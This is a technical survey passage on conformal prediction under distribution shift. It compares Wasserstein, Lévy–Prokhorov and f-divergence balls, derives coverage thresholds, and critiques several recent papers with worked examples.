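Wang's master's thesis extends the work on Lévy–Prokhorov balls to W_2 balls. It characterizes the worst-case quantile but calls the problem intractable, because the answer depends on the shape of the original score CDF.

The difficulty in computing q is that P is unknown. For a known list of scores, C(q) is a sum of p-th powers that never decreases as q increases, so bisection still finds the solution quickly.

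The Lévy–Prokhorov proof uses the value of F_P at only one calibration score, and the rank argument bounds the average of that value for every P. The Wasserstein threshold also depends on the distances between q and the scores below it, which can't be determined from ranks. Substituting the empirical distribution of the calibration scores for P may give a reasonable threshold, but the rank argument doesn't prove that this threshold achieves the target coverage.

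### A distribution-free threshold from Markov's inequality

The following route to a guarantee is derived here from results already established. By Markov's inequality, a W_p ball of radius r lies inside the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with local radius ε and global radius

ρ = (r/ε)^p.

For these radii, the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold is ε plus the calibration score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉. It guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α over the whole W_p ball for any ε chosen before seeing the calibration scores. Choosing ε afterwards to get the lowest threshold would make the rank depend on the scores, and the proof assumes a fixed rank.

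For the uniform scores with p = 1, the threshold is 0.9 + r/ε + ε. It is smallest when ε = √r, about 0.032, where it equals 0.963. The exact threshold is 0.945. With p = 2, the smallest threshold over ε is 0.919, and the exact one is 0.914. For the list of 999 calibration scores, p = 1 and ε = 0.03 give ρ = 1/30, rank 934 and a threshold of 0.964.

For any r, some ε gives a finite threshold as long as 1/(n + 1) is less than α, which makes the calibration set more than large enough for ordinary conformal prediction to give one. A larger r only requires a larger ε.

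The route loses some precision because the Lévy–Prokhorov ball is much bigger than the W_1 ball. With ε = 0.032, it allows every score to rise by 0.032, which is an average movement of 32 times the W_1 budget.

### Counting near misses in part

A tighter threshold, also derived here, counts scores just below q as partial misses. Fix ε in advance and assign to each score S the penalty

L(q, S) = (1 − ((q − S)₊/ε)^p)₊.

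The penalty is 1 if S is at or above q, 0 if S is at least ε below it, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Suppose a score moves from S to S′ and ends above q. If S was below q, it moved by more than q − S, so L(q, S) + (|S′ − S|/ε)^p is at least 1. If S was already at or above q, the penalty alone is 1. Averaging over a coupling gives, for every Q in the W_p ball,

Q(score above q) ≤ average of L(q, S) under P + (r/ε)^p.

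To calibrate, we take the smallest q for which

(1 + L(q, S₁) + … + L(q, S_n))/(n + 1) + (r/ε)^p ≤ α.

The proof uses one more score drawn from P. If we knew its penalty, we could use it in the sum instead of the 1, which would give a threshold no higher than q. That threshold wouldn't depend on the order of the n + 1 scores, so the extra score's average penalty would equal the average over all of them, which is at most α − (r/ε)^p. Raising the threshold to q cannot increase the penalty, so the bound above gives coverage of at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets. *Conformal risk control*, an extension of conformal prediction to losses other than a missed label, uses the same argument.

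This penalty is never larger than the one implicit in the Markov route, which counts every score within ε below q as a full miss. For the list of 999 scores with p = 1 and ε = 0.03, the threshold falls from 0.964 to about 0.949. In the population version, ε = 0.045 gives the exact value of 0.945. The best ε depends on the shape of the score distribution, but a poor choice makes the sets larger without invalidating the guarantee. A user could choose ε from the scores of a separate data set.

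### Centring the ball on the data

Another approach centers the ball on the calibration sample instead of P and makes it large enough to contain P with high probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* does this with W_∞ and adds the ball's radius to the sample quantile. The paper contrasts this with ordinary conformal prediction, which accounts for sampling error by using a higher-ranked calibration score.

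The required radius can be large under W_∞. Suppose half the scores under P are near 0 and half are near 10. A sample of 999 scores can't split evenly, so some mass must cross the gap to turn the sample into P, and W_∞ is close to 10. W_2 is smaller when little mass has to cross, because it weights the distance moved by the amount of mass that moves.

*Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) uses a W_2 ball around the sample. It constructs risk-controlling prediction sets, whose guarantee differs from the usual conformal one: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, coverage on new data is at least 1 − α.

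The objective is the largest average loss over all distributions within W_2 distance r of the sample. For coverage, the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The user chooses a set size that keeps this worst-case loss at or below α.

The theorem assumes a radius r_n large enough for the ball to contain P with probability at least 1 − δ. If the user chooses a larger radius r, the excess allows for shift, and the guarantee also holds for every test distribution Q with W_2(P, Q) ≤ r − r_n. The proof bounds the distance from the sample to Q by adding the distances from the sample to P and from P to Q. This uses the triangle inequality, which W_2 satisfies but LP_ε does not.

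### What the theorem assumes

The calibration points must be independent draws from P. The sets must grow with the threshold, and the loss must be bounded, fall as the sets grow, and tend to zero for each data point. The data must also have very light tails, meaning that the average of exp(c‖Z‖^b) is finite for some c > 0 and some b > 2. The normal distribution fails this condition, as do the data in one of the paper's simulations, which have normal noise.

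The size of r_n is a bigger practical problem. Iutzeler and Mazoyer can't compute r_n because it depends on unknown constants. It also shrinks slowly in high dimension d, only like n^(−1/d). With d = 100, going from a thousand calibration points to a million reduces n^(−1/d) by about 7%. Iutzeler and Mazoyer instead set the radius to a constant divided by √n, a common choice in robust optimization. They note that the known proofs of this faster rate don't cover their loss, mainly because the loss jumps from 0 to 1.

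For prediction intervals, they obtain an explicit formula when only the labels can move. It gives the same threshold as C(q) = r² with p = 2 and the calibration scores in place of P. Points near the edge of the interval move just outside it, and the others stay where they are. Their proof that a large enough set always exists has a gap, because it treats a limit that holds for each data point as if it held for all of them at once, which fails for intervals around unbounded labels. The formula fills this gap when only the labels move, because C(q) grows without limit.

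### Simulations with and without a shift

Iutzeler and Mazoyer tested the method on simulated data with five input variables. They used 500 points to fit a linear model, 250 to calibrate and 250 to evaluate, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and repeated this 100 times. They compared their bounds with the standard Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, which add a margin for sampling error to the observed error rate. The Wasserstein bounds gave shorter intervals, and their coverage was acceptable and slightly closer to the target.

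The simulated shift added normal noise to the test inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate and a mean of 0.25 in the first. The reported Wasserstein distance is 0.612. Adding the rule-of-thumb radius of 0.894 for sampling error gives 1.506, which is consistent with the results. A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift, 1 was enough only without it, and 2 gave satisfactory coverage with it. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals were so wide that they also withstood the shift, although their theory does not guarantee this.

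The agreement is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. 0.612 is the root-mean-square size of the added noise, which is only an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions. The experiment also uses the explicit formula for its bound, which allows only the labels to move, but the simulated shift moved only the inputs. A linear model with large coefficients turns a small change in the inputs into a large change in the score, and the radius doesn't account for that. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a radius of 2 was enough.

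### Training and calibrating on the same data

The large radius does let the user fit the model and choose the threshold on the same data, whereas split conformal prediction needs separate data for each. This works because, if the ball around the sample contains the test distribution, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss for every threshold and every model at once.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer compared two ways of fitting a degree-four polynomial to 200 points from a curve with normal noise. One used ordinary regression followed by calibration. The other, joint training, directly minimized the worst-case miss rate for a given interval width. Joint training gave a smaller bound on the miss rate and fewer misses on 1,000 new points at every width they tried.

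However, the jointly trained models were worse as ordinary predictors. The loss doesn't depend on how far a point lies outside the interval, so reducing a large error doesn't lower the loss unless it brings the point inside. When the intervals are very wide, almost any curve that follows the general trend does equally well by this loss.

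## How do the admitted shifts differ from those of f-divergence balls?

A Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov ball limits how far probability mass moves. An f-divergence ball limits how much more or less likely each outcome becomes, regardless of the distance between outcomes. If vans become more common in a car park, an f-divergence depends on their old and new shares but not on how much a van differs from a car. Each kind of ball contains some everyday shifts that the other includes only at a large radius, if at all.

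### Measuring a shift by reweighting

For distributions on finitely many values, an f-divergence is

D_f(Q‖P) = sum over z of P(z) · f(Q(z)/P(z)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, trace the family to work by Ali and Silvey and by Csiszár, which dates from the 1960s.

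The function f sets the penalty for each value t of the density ratio dQ/dP. Kullback–Leibler divergence uses t log t, and chi-square uses (t − 1)². Total variation uses max(t − 1, 0), which adds up the amounts by which Q exceeds P.

Suppose 95% of the vehicles in a car park are cars and 5% are vans, and the share of vans rises to 8%. The ratio of new to old share is 1.6 for vans and about 0.968 for cars, so the chi-square divergence is 0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.032², or about 0.019. The total variation distance is 0.03.

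### A higher quantile level

Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst-case quantile over an f-divergence ball is an ordinary quantile of P at a higher level. The level depends on f, the radius and the coverage target, but not on P.

To see why, we fix a threshold q and let β be the fraction of scores under P at or below it. The cheapest way to lower coverage from β to z is to multiply the probability of every score up to q by z/β and that of every score above q by (1 − z)/(1 − β). Because f is convex, uneven factors on either side of q would only add to the cost. The lowest coverage in a ball of radius r is therefore the smallest z for which

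β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r.

For chi-square, the left side simplifies to (z − β)²/(β(1 − β)), so the worst-case coverage is

β − √(rβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. Cauchois and colleagues print an extra factor of 2 under the root. That factor belongs to ½(t − 1)², the function with which they define chi-square a page earlier, and not to the (t − 1)² that they name beside the formula.

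The user needs the β at which the worst-case coverage equals 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.019, this is β = 0.934. The temperature forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 degree, so the threshold is 0.934 degrees.

With n calibration scores drawn independently from P, the corrected method of Cauchois and colleagues takes the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)β⌉, which is the 935th when n = 999. The probability that a new score from P is at or below this score varies with the calibration set and averages at least 0.935. Worst-case coverage is a convex function of that probability, so average worst-case coverage is at least the function's value at 0.935, which is just above 90%.

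The level β stays below 1 for any finite chi-square radius, and at r = 1 it is only 0.992. The threshold for a chi-square ball also can't exceed the highest score that P allows, because reweighting creates no new scores. But for total variation and Lévy–Prokhorov balls, the threshold becomes infinite once the fraction of replaced points exceeds α.

### Three shifts in a car park

Suppose the data are vehicle lengths, with every car 400 cm long and every van 600 cm. After calibration, the sensor might start adding 1 cm to every reading, or the share of vans might rise from 5% to 8%, or 1,200 cm buses, absent from the calibration data, might replace some of the cars and make up 2% of the vehicles.

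The table gives each distance between P and Q and compares it with a small radius.

| Ball and radius | Sensor adds 1 cm | Vans rise from 5% to 8% | 2% of vehicles are buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1, 1 cm | 1 cm, inside | 6 cm, outside | 16 cm, outside |
| W_∞, 1 cm | 1 cm, inside | 200 cm, outside | 600 cm, outside |
| LP with ε = 1 cm, ρ = 0.03 | 0, inside | 0.03, inside | 0.02, inside |
| TV, 0.03 | 1, outside | 0.03, inside | 0.02, inside |
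| Chi-square, 0.02 | infinite, outside | 0.019, inside | infinite, outside |

Under the sensor fault, the readings are 401 and 601, which P never produces, so total variation is at its maximum and chi-square is infinite. Chi-square is also infinite with the buses, and would be even if only one vehicle in a million were a bus.

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains each of the three shifts. If all three happen together, ρ has to be 0.05, because 5% of the vehicles change from cars to something else. A W_1 ball with a radius of 16 cm also contains each shift, but it allows every reading to be off by 16 cm.

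For larger changes in the make-up of a population, the chi-square ball can be the only one of these balls that gives a usable threshold, even though the table makes it look like the weakest choice. In the clinic example, where the share of children rises from 30% to 50%, a Lévy–Prokhorov ball may need ρ = 0.2, which is too large for a 90% target. The chi-square divergence is 0.2²/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.19, and a ball of that radius requires the 0.972 quantile. For exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, this raises the threshold from 2.30 to 3.58.

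Chi-square gives a finite answer here because it depends on how common the growing group was before the shift. The clinic's shift multiplies the number of children by 5/3. Moving a further 20% of the mass above a threshold that only 2.8% of scores exceed would make those scores about eight times as likely. Total variation is 0.2 for both shifts, but chi-square is 0.19 for the first and about 1.47 for the second, so the chi-square ball excludes the second.

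Chi-square balls lose their advantage over total variation balls when the group is rare. Guarding against the increase in vans requires the 0.934 quantile with chi-square and the 0.930 quantile with total variation. For a group that grows from 30% to 33%, chi-square requires only the 0.918 quantile, while total variation still requires the 0.930 quantile.

One of the inequalities that Sason and Verdú collect is, in the notation used here, chi-square ≥ 4 · TV² when total variation is at most one half. A chi-square ball of radius r, for r up to 1, therefore lies inside the total variation ball of radius (√r)/2. For r = 0.019 that radius is 0.069, and using it would raise the quantile level to 0.969 instead of 0.934. Total variation gives no upper bound on chi-square, as the bus example shows.

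### Must Q stay where P has mass?

Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls around P contain only distributions that are *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, meaning that they put no mass where P has none. Aolaritei and colleagues call this a key limitation of f-divergences and present the Lévy–Prokhorov ball as a way around it. However, not all f-divergences have this limitation. Total variation is an f-divergence, and its ball includes distributions that put some mass where P has none.

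The sum in the definition above doesn't say what to do when P(z) = 0. The general definition adds a term for this new mass:

(mass that Q puts where P has none) × (limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity).

Sason and Verdú derive the term by rewriting the divergence with the roles of P and Q exchanged, and *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021) gives it in the same form. The limit is the amount that each unit of new mass adds to the divergence. If the limit is infinite, any new mass makes the divergence infinite, so no ball contains a distribution with new mass. If it is finite, balls can contain distributions with some new mass.

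| Divergence | f(t) | Limit of f(t)/t | Can Q put mass where P has none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, Q from P | t log t | infinite | no |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | infinite | no |
| Total variation | max(t − 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | ½ | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2) | log 2 | yes |
| Kullback–Leibler, P from Q | t − 1 − log t | 1 | yes |

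The two Kullback–Leibler rows differ only in direction. The first is infinite if Q produces a value that P never does, and the second is infinite if Q never produces a value that P does. For the buses, the second is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.93), or about 0.02. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) mainly uses the second, so whether a "Kullback–Leibler ball" allows new values depends on which direction a paper uses.

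Whether Aolaritei and colleagues' criticism applies to the method of Cauchois and colleagues depends on the version. The August 2020 version considers only functions for which f(t)/t goes to infinity. That condition excludes total variation and forces Q to be absolutely continuous, so the criticism is correct for this version. A later version drops the condition, uses total variation as an example and states a coverage guarantee for it. It also explains how to compute the worst-case quantile over a Wasserstein ball of score distributions, which again may contain new values.

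The later version still defines the divergence as an integral of f applied to the density ratio, without the term for new mass. Taken literally, that integral leaves out the buses. Cauchois and colleagues use f(t) = |t − 1| for total variation and state that the integral equals twice the total variation distance. Twice the distance is 0.04 here, but the integral gives only 0.02, all of it from the cars, since the vans contribute nothing. The term for new mass supplies the other 0.02, so the identity holds for shifts that add new mass only if that term is included.

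When new mass is allowed, their quantile formula needs correcting if the total variation radius exceeds α. The formula caps the quantile level at 1 and returns the highest score under P, but the true worst case is infinite. The condition in the 2020 version ruled this case out.

For smaller radii, allowing new mass (probability where P has none) doesn't change the threshold. When some scores under P exceed the threshold, the worst-case distribution can reduce coverage just as much by making those scores more likely as by adding higher ones. Allowing new mass still matters because the guarantee then covers test distributions that include objects absent from P, such as buses.

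If a sensor fault leaves P and Q with no values in common, any f-divergence between them equals f(0) plus the limit of f(t)/t as t → ∞, whether the readings are off by a centimetre or a kilometre. For total variation this is 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution. Unlike f-divergence balls, Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods take into account how far the readings move. Absolute continuity is a less general difference, because f-divergence balls require it only for some choices of f.

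### Mapping data to scores without a Lipschitz constant

Unlike the local radius ε, the radius of an f-divergence ball needs no Lipschitz constant, because an f-divergence never grows when a function maps the data to scores:

D_f(s#Q‖s#P) ≤ D_f(Q‖P) for every score function s.

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds even if the score is discontinuous, because a score function can only merge the probabilities of data points with equal scores. Suppose two points each have probability 0.1 under P, and Q gives them 0.15 and 0.05. Together they contribute 0.05 to the chi-square divergence. If they have the same score, that score has probability 0.2 under both distributions and contributes zero. In general, the ratio of Q to P for a score is an average of the ratios for the data points with that score, and a convex function of an average is at most the average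 of the function.

Cauchois and colleagues use this inequality to extend their guarantee from scores to data. If the data distribution shifts by at most r, the score distribution does too, so the guarantee still holds with the same threshold.

For chi-square and Kullback–Leibler, the step from the data ball to the score ball is also exact, meaning that every distribution in the score ball comes from some distribution in the data ball. We can construct that data distribution by reweighting each data point by the ratio of the new score density to the original one at its score. Its divergence from P then equals the divergence between the two score distributions, so it lies in the data ball. The Lipschitz argument does not guarantee this converse.

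### Probability or logarithm

An f-divergence between score distributions also stays the same if we replace the score with a strictly increasing function of it. This relabels each value without changing its probabilities under P and Q, or their ratio, so the quantile level and the prediction set stay the same. The global radius ρ shares this property because it only changes the rank of the calibration score, but the local radius ε does not.

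The classifier scores 1 − p and −log p, where p is the probability of the label and the logarithm is natural, put the labels in the same order, so ordinary conformal prediction returns the same sets with either. Suppose the calibration score at the required rank has p = 0.20, and the user adds ε = 0.1.

| Score | Threshold before adding ε | Threshold after | Labels included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.80 | 0.90 | p of at least 0.10 |
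| −log p | 1.61 | 1.71 | p of at least 0.18 |

To reach the same set with the logarithm, ε would have to be about 0.69, but no fixed conversion exists between the two scores. If the calibration score had p = 0.50, the matching value would be 0.22. If it had p = 0.05, adding 0.1 to the first score would admit every label, which the logarithm can't match with any finite ε. A radius chosen for one score therefore can't be carried over to another, which is easy to overlook once the Lipschitz constant has dropped out of the notation.

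The prediction sets depend on the scale of the score when a Lipschitz bound is used to add the same constant to every score. Robust calibration instead takes the threshold from the highest score near each calibration point, and it gives identical sets for 1 − p and −log p. The same nearby point maximizes both scores, so the ranks agree. A local radius measured in data units therefore does not depend on the score's scale.

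### Scores can overlap when the data don't

Suppose each record in a data set includes its date, and every test record is later than every calibration record. P and Q then have no records in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the chi-square divergence is infinite, even if only the dates have changed. If the model ignores the date and the rest of the record has the same distribution as before, the score distributions are identical and every f-divergence between them is zero.

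Even when the data distributions overlap, an f-divergence between them can be very large in high dimension. Suppose the data have 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and every mean rises by 0.1. The chi-square divergence is e^0.01 − 1, or about 0.01, for one coordinate, and e^10 − 1, or about 22,000, for all 1,000 together. With a ball of that larger radius, a finite threshold at 90% coverage requires at least 2.2 million calibration scores. But if the score depends on only one coordinate, the chi-square divergence between the score distributions is at most about 0.01.

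Cauchois and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by defining the ambiguity set directly on the scores. Their guarantee covers every data distribution whose score distribution lies in the ball, even if the data don't overlap with the calibration data. With Kullback–Leibler or chi-square, only the score distribution of Q has to be absolutely continuous with respect to the calibration score distribution. For example, photographs from a new camera may all differ from the old ones yet produce scores in the same range.

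Mapping the data to scores can also reverse which of two balls gives the smaller prediction sets. In the clinic example, the ball around the data distribution required an infinite threshold with total variation and the 0.972 quantile with chi-square. Suppose again that the model's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for adults and from 0 to 1.1 for children. The score distributions then differ by 0.018 in total variation and 0.012 in chi-square. The required quantile levels are 0.918 for total variation and 0.929 for chi-square, so total variation now gives the smaller sets.

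Whether a chi-square ball around the score distribution P can contain an upward drift depends on how the largest scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each rises by 0.05, then 5% of the test scores exceed 1, where P has no mass. The chi-square divergence is then infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the drift. For exponential scores with mean 1, which have no upper limit, the same drift gives a divergence of e^0.05 − 1, or about 0.051.

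A chi-square ball of that radius contains the drift, which makes every score above 0.05 about 5% more likely. But its threshold for 90% coverage is 2.99, compared with 2.35 for a W_∞ ball of radius 0.05, because it also contains a reweighting that roughly doubles the probability of the largest 5% of scores and changes the probabilities of the rest only slightly.

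## Can a measured Wasserstein distance replace a worst-case ball?

The methods described so far guard against every distribution within a radius that the user sets before seeing test data. A user who has test data could instead estimate how far the test scores lie from the calibration scores, and use that distance to bound the loss of coverage or to train a model that reduces it. This often gives smaller sets than a worst-case method. However, a coverage guarantee then requires labels from the test distribution or an assumption about them.

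P and Q are again the distributions of the calibration and test scores. The *coverage gap* at a threshold q is |F_P(q) − F_Q(q)|, so it counts coverage above the target as well as below it.

### From W_1 to a loss of coverage

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the coverage gap at any threshold by

√(2L · W_1(P, Q)),

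where L is now the highest value of the density of P, not a Lipschitz constant. They cite a 2011 survey by Nathan Ross for the inequality.

A short geometric argument confirms the constant 2. On a line, W_1 is the area between the two CDFs. Suppose F_Q is lower than F_P by δ at the threshold q. Moving left from q, F_P falls by at most L per unit of score, and F_Q does not rise. The area between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height δ and base δ/L, so W_1 ≥ δ²/(2L), which gives the bound δ ≤ √(2L·W_1). If F_Q is higher than F_P at q, the same triangle lies to the right of q.

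Without a limit on the density, even a tiny Wasserstein distance could remove all coverage. If every calibration error is exactly 0.9 degrees, the threshold is 0.9, and coverage falls from 100% to zero if every error then grows by 0.0001 degrees. The factor L also makes the bound independent of units, because switching to tenths of a degree makes W_1 ten times as large and L a tenth as large.

For temperature errors spread evenly between 0 and 1 degree, L is 1. A drift of 0.05 degrees gives W_1 = 0.05, and the bound allows a coverage loss of 31.6 percentage points, although the true loss is 5. No smaller bound is possible from L and W_1 alone, because raising only the errors between 0.584 and 0.900 to just above 0.900 takes the same average movement and lowers coverage from 90% to 58.4%. The bound is therefore still a worst case over a W_1 ball, with its radius measured from data instead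 of guessed.

For other distributions the bound can be even looser, because it uses L, the highest density anywhere, when only the density near the threshold matters. Exponential scores with mean 1 have a density of 1 at zero but only 0.1 at the 0.9 quantile. With W_1 = 0.001 and a 90% target, the bound allows coverage to fall by 4.5 percentage points, but the largest possible loss is about 1.45. Correia and Louizos (2025) make a similar criticism in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, noting that the bound is the same for every target level and so is loose for most of them.

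### Why labelled test data make the bound unnecessary

Measuring W_1 between the scores directly requires labelled test examples, but a user who has those can calibrate on them and get the ordinary conformal guarantee under Q without any bound on the shift.

The measured distance is also a poor way to estimate coverage. Suppose the user draws two samples of 1,000 scores each from the same uniform distribution P. Sampling error alone makes W_1 between the samples about 0.014 on average, and the square root in the bound turns this into about 17 percentage points. Counting how many scores in the second sample exceed the threshold estimates coverage with a standard error of about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues give a version of their bound that allows for sampling error, but it contains unknown constants.

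W_1 is more useful as a training objective because it changes smoothly as the scores move. The miss rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient.

### Separating changes in inputs from changes in labels

A *covariate shift* changes how often each input occurs, as when summer turns to winter in the temperature example. A *concept shift* changes the distribution of the label for a given input, as when the thermometer drifts.

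Xu and colleagues separate the two with an intermediate score distribution R, whose inputs come from the test distribution but whose labels follow the old relation to the inputs. The triangle inequality gives

W_1(P, Q) ≤ W_1(P, R) + W_1(R, Q).

The first term comes from the covariate shift and the second from the concept shift. The paper's proof assumes the label is a noiseless function of the input, but the inequality also holds for noisy labels.

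Weighting each calibration score by the ratio of the test density to the calibration density at its input turns P into R and, if the ratio is exact, removes the first term. But it doesn't always bring the calibration scores closer to the test scores. Suppose winter days are easier to forecast, which lowers every error by 0.05, while the thermometer's drift raises every error by 0.05. P and Q are then identical, but R is 0.05 away from Q. On one of the traffic data sets, from Seattle, weighting did increase the distance.

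Xu and colleagues also bound the two terms by distances between the inputs and between the labels. The first bound is the Lipschitz argument. The second uses a constant η, which is the largest ratio of the difference in errors to the difference in labels over all pairs of inputs, where one input's label follows the old relation and the other's follows the new. η is usually infinite. If the temperature is 13 degrees on two days and the forecasts are 10 and 12, the errors differ by 2 but the labels differ by 0, so the ratio has no finite bound. The training method works with the scores directly, so it doesn't need η.

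### Training with a Wasserstein penalty

Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction (Xu and colleagues) requires labelled data from several sources, such as different roads or regions. It assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of these sources in unknown proportions.

Training starts by estimating the input density of each source and of the calibration data. In each round, the algorithm scores the calibration examples with the current model and reweights them to match the inputs of each source in turn. It then measures W_1 between the reweighted scores and that source's own scores. The model is trained to minimize

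prediction loss + β · (sum of these distances over the sources),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the user estimates the density of the test inputs, reweights the calibration scores once more, and takes their 1 − α quantile as the threshold. This last step requires test inputs but no test labels.

As printed, the algorithm uses the same calibration examples in the penalty and in the final threshold. The rank argument therefore doesn't apply, even without a shift, because it requires a score function that doesn't depend on the calibration data.

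Xu and colleagues ran experiments on six regression data sets. One contains measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They divided these measurements into three sources and altered them to create shifts. Three data sets contain traffic speeds on ten road segments each, and two contain influenza cases, one from ten American states and the other from ten Japanese prefectures. All methods used a small neural network with two hidden layers. They repeated the sampling ten times and tested on random mixtures of the sources.

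Over these data sets and target levels from 10% to 90%, the average coverage gap was 3.2 percentage points. The prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that guards against every mixture of the sources. Since coverage on a mixture is a weighted average of coverage on the sources, that method only needs a threshold high enough for every source. It doesn't use a Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov ball, so the 37% doesn't show how much smaller the sets are than those built with such a ball.

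The comparison is also uneven because the worst-case method aims for coverage of at least 1 − α, while a gap of 3.2 points can mean too little coverage. For a more even comparison, Xu and colleagues used the lower bound 1 − α − α_D with α = 0.1, where α_D is the largest coverage gap on any one source at the chosen threshold. They gave the worst-case method the same reduced target. The average reduction in set size was then 26.9%. Sets were smaller on four data sets, about equal on the Seattle data and larger on the wing-noise data. The bound doesn't involve W_1. It also isn't a finite-sample guarantee, because in practice the user has to estimate both α_D and the density ratios.

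The penalty also increases prediction errors, so ordinary conformal sets were always smaller than the regularized ones. Xu and colleagues used a different β for each data set and often for each target level. At the 90% target, β ranged from 8 to 20. A user would have to tune β on held-out mixtures of the source data.

Density estimation is another weak point. Results were worst on the wing-noise data, which had the most input variables (five) and the smallest calibration set (500 examples). At the 80% target, dropping the weights reduced the average gap from 3.1 to 2.3 points, but the weighted sets were 28% smaller than the unweighted ones.

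### The gap averaged over all levels

Correia and Louizos avoid the square root by bounding a different quantity. The *total coverage gap* is the average of the coverage gap over all α between 0 and 1. They prove that it is at most

A = ∫ p(v) |F_P(v) − F_Q(v)| dv ≤ L · W_1(P, Q),

where p is the density of P.

To see why, let α vary evenly from 0 to 1. The threshold then runs through the quantiles of P, so it has the same distribution as a calibration score. The average gap is the average of |F_P − F_Q| at a score drawn from P, which is A. Replacing the density p with its maximum L shows that A is at most L times W_1, the area between the CDFs. With a real calibration sample, the threshold is random, and A is only an upper bound on the average gap.

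For the drift of 0.05 degrees, A is 0.0488 and L · W_1 is 0.05. Both are close to the true coverage loss of 5 points at the 90% target, but only because a drift affects nearly all levels equally.

A small average can hide a large loss at one level. If we replace each score v by F_P(v), the calibration scores become evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the triangle argument gives

gap at any one level ≤ √(2A).

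This derivation is not in either paper. It needs no separate density bound and is never worse than the bound of Xu and colleagues, because A is at most L · W_1. But it again involves a square root, so an average gap of one percentage point still allows a gap of 14 points at the 90% target. In the temperature example, this happens if the errors between 0.759 and 0.900 all rise to just above 0.900 and the rest do not change.

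The average coverage gap can rank two shifts in the wrong order for a given target. To show the advantage of W_1 over total variation, Xu and colleagues describe two shifts of scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first moves the top 5% of scores down into the range from 0.90 to 0.95, and the second moves the top 4% to the bottom of the range. The average gaps are 0.25 and 3.84 points. But at a 95% target, the first shift changes coverage by 5 points and the second by only 4, the same order that total variation gives.

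*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives a bound at one level that involves neither a density nor a square root. It applies W_1 to the distribution of coverage across possible calibration sets instead of to the scores. Without a shift, this is the Beta distribution described earlier. Average coverage differs from k/(n + 1) by at most the W_1 distance between that Beta distribution and the distribution of coverage under Q. With 999 calibration scores and a drift of 0.05, both the distance and the loss in average coverage are 5 points. But the user must already know the coverage under Q to compute the distance.

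### Bounding the gap without test labels

In classification, the model assigns a score to every possible label, so the true score of an unlabelled test input must be one of those scores. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is one minus the probability, the true score is 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9.

Correia and Louizos collect the lowest score of each test input into one distribution, Q_low, and the highest into another, Q_high. The unknown CDF of the true scores lies between the CDFs of these two. Applying the triangle inequality through each of them and averaging the results gives a bound on the total coverage gap that contains no test labels:

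½ L · [W_1(P, Q_low) + W_1(P, Q_high) + mean of Q_high − mean of Q_low].

They also give a tighter version that weights the gaps between the CDFs by p, as in A.

Neither version can reach zero unless Q_low and Q_high are the same, so a large value doesn't prove that the data have shifted. To narrow the range, Correia and Louizos also try a second pair of distributions. The lower one uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's probabilities, and the upper one uses the scores of labels drawn uniformly at random. This pair usually contains the true distribution in their experiments, but the lower distribution can be too high. For example, if a model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, every true score is 0.4, but a label drawn from the model has a higher score 40% of the time.

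### Learning weights for the calibration scores

Correia and Louizos weight each calibration example, adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the label-free bound, and take the threshold from the weighted scores. The model stays the same.

Once the weighted calibration distribution lies between Q_low and Q_high, the first two distances in the W_1 version add up to the difference between the means of Q_low and Q_high. The bound is then L times that difference, so the weights can lower it only by reducing L, the peak of the weighted score density. For an accurate classifier, most calibration scores are close to zero, so flattening the peak moves weight towards higher scores and raises the threshold. A higher threshold helps when a shift has made the classifier worse, but the weights raise it even without a shift. Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first, because their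 method can otherwise make coverage less accurate.

They tested the method with 300 labelled calibration examples and 300 unlabelled test inputs. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at several levels of severity. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and the calibration and test photographs come from different cameras. The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The last column shows what calibration on labelled test data would achieve.

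| Test data | No correction | Lowest and highest scores | Model and uniform labels | Labelled test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24.4) | 85.2% (37.5) | 88.2% (46.2) | 90.0% (51.6) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 92.7% (17.8) | 94.8% (29.4) | 89.8% (10.7) |
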